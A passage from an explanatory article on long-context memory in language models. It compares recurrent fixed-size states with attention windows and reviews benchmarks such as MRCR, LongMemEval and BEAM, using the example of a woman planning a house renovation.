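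Deleting half of a model's memory creates a condition that never occurred in training, which could explain some of the failures. The researchers therefore also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another, so that both halves were intact. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the fact from the first text in the language specified in the second.

The recurrent state also produced false memories. After a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the state tended to identify "sleep" as a listed word. After "sunflower" and "moonlight", they tended to do the same with "sunlight". The state held the subject of the list and the parts of its words, but not which parts belonged together. In the renovation conversation, a model with such a memory might retain the mentions of stairs and 71 centimetres, but not that the stairs were 71 centimetres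 wide.

This fits the earlier suspicion that the recurrent layers in hybrids never learn to look up facts because the hybrids look them up in their cache. Recurrent states can still hold exact facts, since Lindqvist and Orvieto's layers held thousands.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found a similar division in models without any attention layers. They looked at how well the models predicted rare words on their second appearance, at least 512 tokens after the first. When the preceding word was different the second time, Kimi Delta Attention predicted the rare word almost as well as ordinary attention did. When the preceding word was the same, so that the rare word could be predicted by matching the earlier pair, Kimi Delta Attention gave it about 1.7 times less probability than ordinary attention did. Its memory held good information about which words belonged in the text, but worse information about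 which word had followed which.

Taken together, the experiments suggest roughly this order, from safest to most at risk:

| What the user said earlier | In a fixed-size memory |
|---|---|
| Language, tone and style of reply | Usually survives |
| Subject and general drift | Survives, but things that never came up may seem familiar |
| Preferences that come up repeatedly | Likely to survive, since later turns reinforce them |
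| A running total or current status | Can survive if the model has learned to update it |
| Exact names and numbers | Often lost, or attached to the wrong thing |
| Order of events and dates | Often lost |
| A detail mentioned once, with no sign that it will matter | Most at risk |

The rows on preferences and dates are partly inference, because the experiments tested personas and positions in a list instead. The age of information also affects how well it is retained, but the effect varies by design. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying test, designs with a delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.4 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain linear attention was slightly more accurate at the beginning.

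Losses in a recurrent state are also gradual. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) counts this as an advantage over memories that discard whole entries when they are full. That is probably true for averages, but for the woman, an imprecise memory may be worse than none. A model that retains only a rough value, somewhere in the seventies, might tell her that the stove will fit instead of asking her for the width.

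### Keeping track of things that change

Fixed-size memories have an advantage in tasks that require tracking a small state through many changes. Suppose the woman has five numbered boxes, one in each of five rooms, and reports hundreds of swaps, such as "I swapped the kitchen box with the study box". The boxes can be arranged in only 120 ways, so seven bits are enough to record the current arrangement. A recurrent model can update those seven bits after each swap and then discard the swap itself.

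An ordinary transformer has every swap in its cache but must work out their combined effect in a fixed number of layers. Zhou cites results showing that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps. Certain recurrent models can recognize every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in a single reading. Tracking the five boxes is a problem of this kind. Under the standard but unproven assumption that TC⁰ doesn't contain all such problems, no transformer of fixed depth can track the boxes through an unlimited number of swaps.

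This applies only to certain recurrent designs, which don't include plain linear attention because it just adds up its inputs. It also applies to a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps. If the transformer writes down the new arrangement after each swap, it can work from the last one and compute only one step at a time. Chat models that reason before answering can do this, but it takes more tokens.

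Jelassi and colleagues mention a test in which a model has to remember a single bit that the text occasionally changes. Transformers made mistakes on texts unlike those in their training, while LSTMs, an old kind of recurrent network, had no difficulty. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that for some prediction tasks, a state space model can match attention with less storage as the text gets longer. It also shows that when a task instead requires picking out the right item by its content, errors accumulate at a steady rate if the model has too little capacity for doing so.

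### Does a longer conversation need a larger memory?

Zhou's theorem rules out a fixed-size memory only if the number of facts to recall keeps growing with the text. The recall task is designed to meet this condition, since every pair is random and any pair may be tested. In conversation, people repeat themselves, and much of what they say replaces something they said before. A house also has a limited number of stairs and doors, so the list of measurements stops growing once she has measured them all.

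The memory system in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's study extracted about 200 facts from a conversation of 102,000 tokens, or about one per 500-token turn. For a rough estimate, suppose each fact takes five associations to store, at 36 numbers each. Each turn then uses 180 numbers, and a memory the size of RxT-Beta's active slots would be full after about 180,000 turns. At 60 turns a day, that would take about eight years.

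That estimate is probably too generous, since the system got about half of the questions wrong, perhaps because it had stored too little. A memory that kept five times as much would fill up in under two years. No current model uses its memory nearly this well over so many turns.

*KDA+* (2026) describes three ways researchers respond to this limit: they make the state larger, let it grow with the logarithm of the text's length, or move part of the memory outside it. Logarithmic growth is an attractive compromise because a conversation a thousand times as long needs only a fixed amount of extra memory. But it is enough only if facts worth keeping become rarer as the conversation goes on.

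Whether the amount a model must remember keeps growing with the conversation depends on what the user asks. If a user wants to know how much she has paid her electrician so far, the model needs one running total, which gains a digit only when the sum grows tenfold. If she wants to know what she paid on a particular Tuesday in March, the model needs a list of every payment and its date, which grows with each new payment.

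## How well models use a long window in conversation

Even when a long context window holds every payment a woman has made to her electrician, with its date, the model may fail to find the one she made on a particular Tuesday in March.

The best-known early warning, the 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*, found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input, and did worse when it was in the middle. According to a set of research notes called *long context*, a 2024 paper reported that Llama 3 could use only half of its 128,000-token window effectively. Chroma's *Context Rot* later tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. All could find a single hidden sentence almost perfectly, but they became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as repeating a series of words. Chroma makes search software, which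 competes with long windows, but other groups have found similar declines.

The best models of late 2026 no longer have an obvious weakness in the middle of the window. Many other models still have trouble with long contexts and similar content.

### Eight similar requests in a million tokens

Finding one odd sentence in a long text is now too easy to distinguish good models from bad ones. The MRCR test is harder because its requests are nearly identical. The user might ask for a poem about the same animal eight times, scattered among other requests, and at the end ask for the sixth poem again. The model has to find all eight and keep them in order.

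The table gives scores on the version with eight such requests, at close to a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collected the first three scores in March. OpenAI published the next two in September, and the last comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which uses Google's own variant of the test.

| Model | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
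| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 million | 54.0% |

OpenAI's best score on this test rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months. At lengths between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes. The requests are scattered throughout the conversation, so a model that neglected the middle of its window couldn't have done this. Willison thought OpenAI might have solved one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

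Other makers haven't shown the same result. Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 91.8% at 128,000 tokens but loses more than a third of that accuracy by a million. Its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scores 97.0% at 128,000 tokens, ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra (93.5%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (81.5%), but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) no longer gives a score for a million tokens. Anthropic's featured benchmarks for Claude Fable 5.2 don't include a long-window test. All these models accept about a million tokens, so the size of a model's window is a poor guide to how well the model uses it.

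The scores suggest that most current models would have little trouble with the renovation conversation at turn 300, when it has about 150,000 tokens. At turn 2,000, the choice of model would matter a great deal. Small differences between tables are less informative because makers run the test differently. For example, DeepSeek's list gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 92.9, compared with 76% here. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so a user who wants a quick reply may get worse performance.

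MRCR has another limitation. Its question names the thing to look for, whereas a question about which stove to buy doesn't mention the stairs.

GraphWalks is closer to that second kind of question. It fills the window with a network of points and, in its harder version, asks the model for a breadth-first search. The model must start at one point, find everything connected to it, then everything connected to those points, and so on, so each step determines what to look for next. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists seven models tested on networks of more than 128,000 tokens, with an average score of 0.35 out of 1 and a best score of 0.80.

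Agentpedia reports newer results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On a test that requires chaining several lookups, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. In an easier version, where the model only has to list the points that lead directly to a given point, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. So a model can be almost perfect at looking something up in a full window and still make mistakes when it has to chain lookups.

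### How similar passages compete

Attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens a model can read, so similar passages take attention from one another. Suppose the right passage scores g higher than each of n similar passages, and nothing else gets any attention. Its share is then

share = 1 / (1 + n e^(−g))

In the earlier example with two staircases, g was 4 and n was 1, so the back stairs got 98% of the attention. By turn 300, the conversation contains many more measurements. If 20 of them match the query as well as the front stairs did, the back stairs' share falls to 73%. With 200, it falls to 21%, and most of what the layer returns comes from the wrong measurements, even though the 71 is still in the cache. The model would then need a gap of 9.3 to get back to 98%.

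A real model has many heads in many layers, and a later layer can refine an earlier layer's result. GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest that a model can learn gaps large enough for a million tokens. Sparse attention helps by leaving out unrelated text, but it helps less with other measurements, which an indexer is most likely to select along with the right one.

Corrections create a different kind of competition, between an old statement and a new one. Suppose that on turn 150 the woman removes a handrail and tells the model that the back stairs are now 76 centimetres wide, so the 74-centimetre stove fits. The window still contains both widths for the same stairs, and a search by content alone can't identify the current one. The model also has to use the order in which they appeared. A recurrent state with a delta rule would have overwritten most or all of the old width, but a model with both widths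 in its window can also answer a question about how wide the stairs used to be.

Stored notes have this problem too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, describes how a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it matches the search better, with nothing to mark it as expired.

### The model's own wrong turns

The window also contains everything the model has written, including its mistakes. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that this can seriously worsen the model's answers within a few turns.

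The experiment used 600 tasks from existing tests, each split into pieces. The tasks included writing code and database queries, solving school mathematics problems and summarizing documents. In one problem, the solver must work out how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rates and the target in later messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models tried each task ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

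On average, the models did 39% worse when a request arrived in pieces over several messages than when they got the original request. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct database queries 97.3% of the time from a full request but 43.8% when the request was spread over a conversation. When the same pieces came as a list in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so dividing the request caused little of the drop by itself. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

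The models mainly became less reliable in conversation. Their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Minimizing the randomness in the models' word choice didn't fix this.

These failures have little to do with the size of the window. Only the summaries involved tens of thousands of tokens, and in a smaller test, two models showed the problem when the request was split across just two messages. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer before they have the information they need, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers. The models also paid more attention to the first and last turns than to those between. This resembles the pattern in *Lost in the Middle*, but it occurred in a conversation that would fit on a page or two.

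Another of their experiments, on four of the six kinds of task, helps separate the effect of scattered information from that of old mistakes.

| How the model gets the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with the earlier ones repeated every time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

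Repeating all the information in the last message raised GPT-4o's score by 17.5 points, so part of its difficulty was in putting the pieces together. Even with extra attempts at the task, it still scored 14 points lower than in the first row, where the last message also contained all the information. The remaining difference was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own failed answers.

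Forgetting would help in such cases. A user whose chat has gone wrong would probably do better to open a new one and restate everything she wants. Compaction could have the same effect if the summary kept her requirements and left out the failed attempts. Filipek's memory has no built-in protection against bad replies, because its encoder processes the model's replies along with the user's messages. Training might make its gates filter out the bad replies.

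A model's old output can also be valuable. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out unfamiliar environments, with software that kept its reasoning between requests and used compaction for longer runs. It scored 62.7% with the test's default software. The two setups may differ in other ways, but the large gap suggests that keeping the right parts of the earlier context matters a great deal.

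### Later work on getting lost

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept the drop but dispute the explanation. They argue that the models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user means. They report that a method based on this view considerably reduces the drop for a range of models.

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) shows that training can remove most of the performance loss that occurs when information arrives over several turns. One copy of a model sees all the information in a single message, and a second copy gets it over several turns and learns to respond as the first does, so no stronger model is needed as a teacher. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance in conversation, compared with an average of 61% for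 the fifteen models in the 2025 study. Since small models can learn this without any change to their attention or memory, the problem in short conversations seems to come mainly from habits acquired in training.

As of May 2026, Chen and colleagues still found the gap in the leading models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and that it takes in new requirements while keeping track of the original request, which earlier models sometimes failed to do. Those are the right behaviors for this problem, but the launch announcement doesn't include a score on Laban and colleagues' test.

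### LongMemEval, question by question

LongMemEval is closer to the renovation case because each of its 500 questions comes after a long history of separate chats, about 100,000 tokens in the standard version. In the March 2026 study of costs, with the whole history in the window, GPT-5-mini answered 82% of the questions correctly and gpt-oss-120b answered 48%.

*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score for Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model. The model answered 22.2% of questions correctly with the history in its window, and 78.0% when a search program instead gave it the ten messages that best matched each question.

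The full-window test used only the most recent 100,000 tokens of each history, so some early messages were missing. The histories average around 110,000 tokens, and losing a tenth of the text can't explain a gap of 56 points. This version of Qwen3 also answers without reasoning first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost nearly half its score on a long-window test when it had to answer without reasoning, so reasoning may account for part of the difference between Qwen3 and GPT-5-mini. All three models had nearly the same text available, but their scores ranged from 22% to 82%.

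Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether it helps to turn a conversation into written memories, such as facts, summaries or linked notes, before searching it. They compared a plain search of the original messages with six systems that create such memories first. The table shows the results when each method could give the model up to 1,000 tokens.

| What the question is about | Questions | Best search of original messages | Best written memory |
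|---|---|---|---|
| A fact from the user in one chat | 64 | 98.4 | 90.6 |
| Something the assistant wrote in one chat | 56 | 96.4 | 92.9 |
| A fact that has changed | 72 | 88.9 | 79.2 |
| The user's preferences | 30 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Facts from several chats | 121 | 74.4 | 69.4 |
| Dates and order in time | 127 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Something nobody mentioned | 30 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| All questions | 500 | 73.2 | 69.0 |

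The best method can differ from row to row, so the scores in a column don't all come from one system. Still, the order of difficulty is clear. With search, a small model nearly always finds the width of the stairs when the question is about the stairs, and it does fairly well when the width has changed. It has much more trouble adding up payments from several chats or working out the order of events, because these tasks require several messages at once and the search may miss one.

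Written memory did better only when the correct answer was that nobody had mentioned the subject. To find out why it did worse elsewhere, the researchers bypassed the search and gave the model the relevant memories directly. Some systems had lost the information when writing the memories, while others had kept it but failed to find it. Building the memories could take hours for one conversation. The choice of search program mattered more than any of this, since replacing a weak one with a better one raised plain search's score from 63.2% to 78.0%. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's extracted facts did worse than a full window partly for the same reasons, and their system was not compared with a good search of the original text.

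Scores on this version of the test are now close to the maximum. *MemStrata* (2026), a memory system that uses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to read what it retrieves, reports 95% under grading that takes sources into account. It also ran the same 500 questions with histories of 1.5 million tokens, or about 500 chats. MemStrata gives the model 24,000 tokens of selected text, which is about 22% of a short history and 1.6% of a long one. The longer histories made almost no difference on questions about a single chat, with 122 correct answers at one length and 123 at the other. Most of the losses were on questions that combined several chats or depended on dates.

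So a system that can search the history can still find a simple fact when the history is fifteen times as long. This helps with the woman's stairs more than with her accounts with the electrician.

### BEAM and conversations of ten million tokens

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that many conversation tests make long histories by joining short chats from different users. The subject changes abruptly at each join, which makes it easy to tell the parts apart. The paper's test, BEAM, has 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, each with one user and a continuing story. Language models wrote the conversations from detailed plans, with changed facts and contradictions added on purpose. Human reviewers then chose 20 questions for each conversation, two for each of ten abilities, for a total of 2,000.

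Human annotators split the ideal answer into separate points, and a language model grades the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each. Questions about the order of events have a separate score based on how well the model's sequence matches the real one. The next table shows some of the results, as percentages, for Llama 4 Maverick, which has a million-token window. LIGHT is the researchers' own system, which combines search, the latest turns and a running set of notes.

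| Type of question | Full window, 100,000 tokens | Full window, 1 million | Search, 1 million | LIGHT, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 51.0 | 48.9 | 43.1 | 47.4 |
| Updated facts | 30.0 | 16.4 | 34.2 | 41.4 |
| Several facts combined | 15.2 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 27.0 |
| Order of events | 19.0 | 21.4 | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Reasoning about time | 10.0 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| Contradictions | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
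| Facts nobody mentioned | 20.0 | 22.1 | 74.2 | 43.5 |
| Average of all ten types | 24.0 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 33.6 |

With ten times as much text, the model found single facts almost as often as before, but its score on updated facts fell by nearly half. We would expect this pattern if old and new versions of a fact compete for attention. The comparison isn't exact, because the conversations at the two lengths are different. Other models also showed different patterns. GPT-4.1-nano scored lower on both kinds of question with the longer text, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores changed little on either.

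Search scores higher than the full window on average only because of the questions about things nobody had mentioned. On these, the model with the full window usually made up an answer, while the one with five search results usually responded that it had no answer. Without those questions, the averages at a million tokens would be 26.3% for the full window and 25.9% for search. LIGHT would still lead with 32.5%, so the notes seem to add something that search alone doesn't.

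No model scored above 6% at spotting contradictions, at any length or with any method. If the woman wrote on turn 20 that the electrician had never been in the basement, and on turn 200 that he had rewired it, a good assistant would point out the conflict. To do so, it has to connect two remarks that may be hundreds of pages apart, neither of which looks wrong alone.

At 10 million tokens, the conversation no longer fitted into any tested model's window, so the full-window models received only the latest part. Llama 4 Maverick's score on single facts fell to 7.5%, compared with 37.5% with search. Llama 4 Scout was available and had a large enough window, but Tavakoli and colleagues couldn't include it because it needed too much computing power.

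All four models in these tests are old and fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, and some of the low scores may be due to the grading. Zhou and colleagues found that the published instructions for the grader left out the question. After they restored it, Qwen3-30B scored 24.4% on the shortest conversations with the text in its window, 56.2% with the best search and 53.9% with the best written memory. The full window is further behind in these results than in the original ones, but they come from the same model that did so badly with a full window on LongMemEval. A model that uses its window as well as GPT-6 Astra does on MRCR might score higher with the full window than with search or written memory.

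### Advertised windows and chat windows

People who use a chat program may not get the window that its maker advertises. Google promises subscribers to its more expensive Gemini plans up to a million tokens, or 1,500 pages. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, reports complaints that the chat program falls far short of this. One user said it could take in a huge file with the first message, but its memory of the conversation then shrank to about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. Others had reported the same problem on Reddit, and some of them found that Google's AI Studio, which gives more direct access to the models, did provide the full window.

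This evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of users, and Google hadn't replied when the article appeared. It is also hard for users to tell whether the program dropped old messages or the model overlooked them. If the figure of 16,000 tokens is right, the width of the stairs would drop out of the context at around turn 35 of the renovation conversation, and a better model couldn't recover it.

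### The missing comparison

The BEAM and LongMemEval results cover full windows, search and written notes, but not learned fixed-size memory. No published test seems to have compared such a memory with a long-window model of similar size on the same long conversations.

Several experiments come close to comparing fixed-size memory with a growing window in long conversations. Filipek's conversations were too short, and Jung and colleagues' longest ones didn't fit in Llama 2's window. The Kimi team tested well-matched models on MRCR, but Kimi Linear has a growing cache as well as a recurrent state, so its score doesn't measure what the recurrent state could do alone.

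A fair test would compare two models of the same size, trained on the same text. One would use full attention, with a window large enough for the whole conversation, and the other would have only a fixed-size memory. Both would need training on conversations about as long as those in the test. BEAM's conversations of 100,000 to a million tokens would be suitable. Its questions come at the end, so the memory couldn't be tailored to them, and they are already sorted by type.

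The researchers should also run the second model with its memory wiped before each question, to see how much it gets right by guessing. Adding a third model of the same size, with transcript search, would make the results easier to judge. Qwen3-30B did so badly with a full window that beating it would prove very little. It would be impressive to beat the same model when it is given ten well-chosen messages. The grader should count wrong answers separately from cases where the model admits it doesn't know.

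If the laboratory results on recall also hold in conversation, the fixed-size memory should do worst on exact details mentioned only once. The most useful figure would be how quickly its score on those details falls as the number of turns since the mention grows, because that would show how long a conversation can get before a user should stop relying on the memory.
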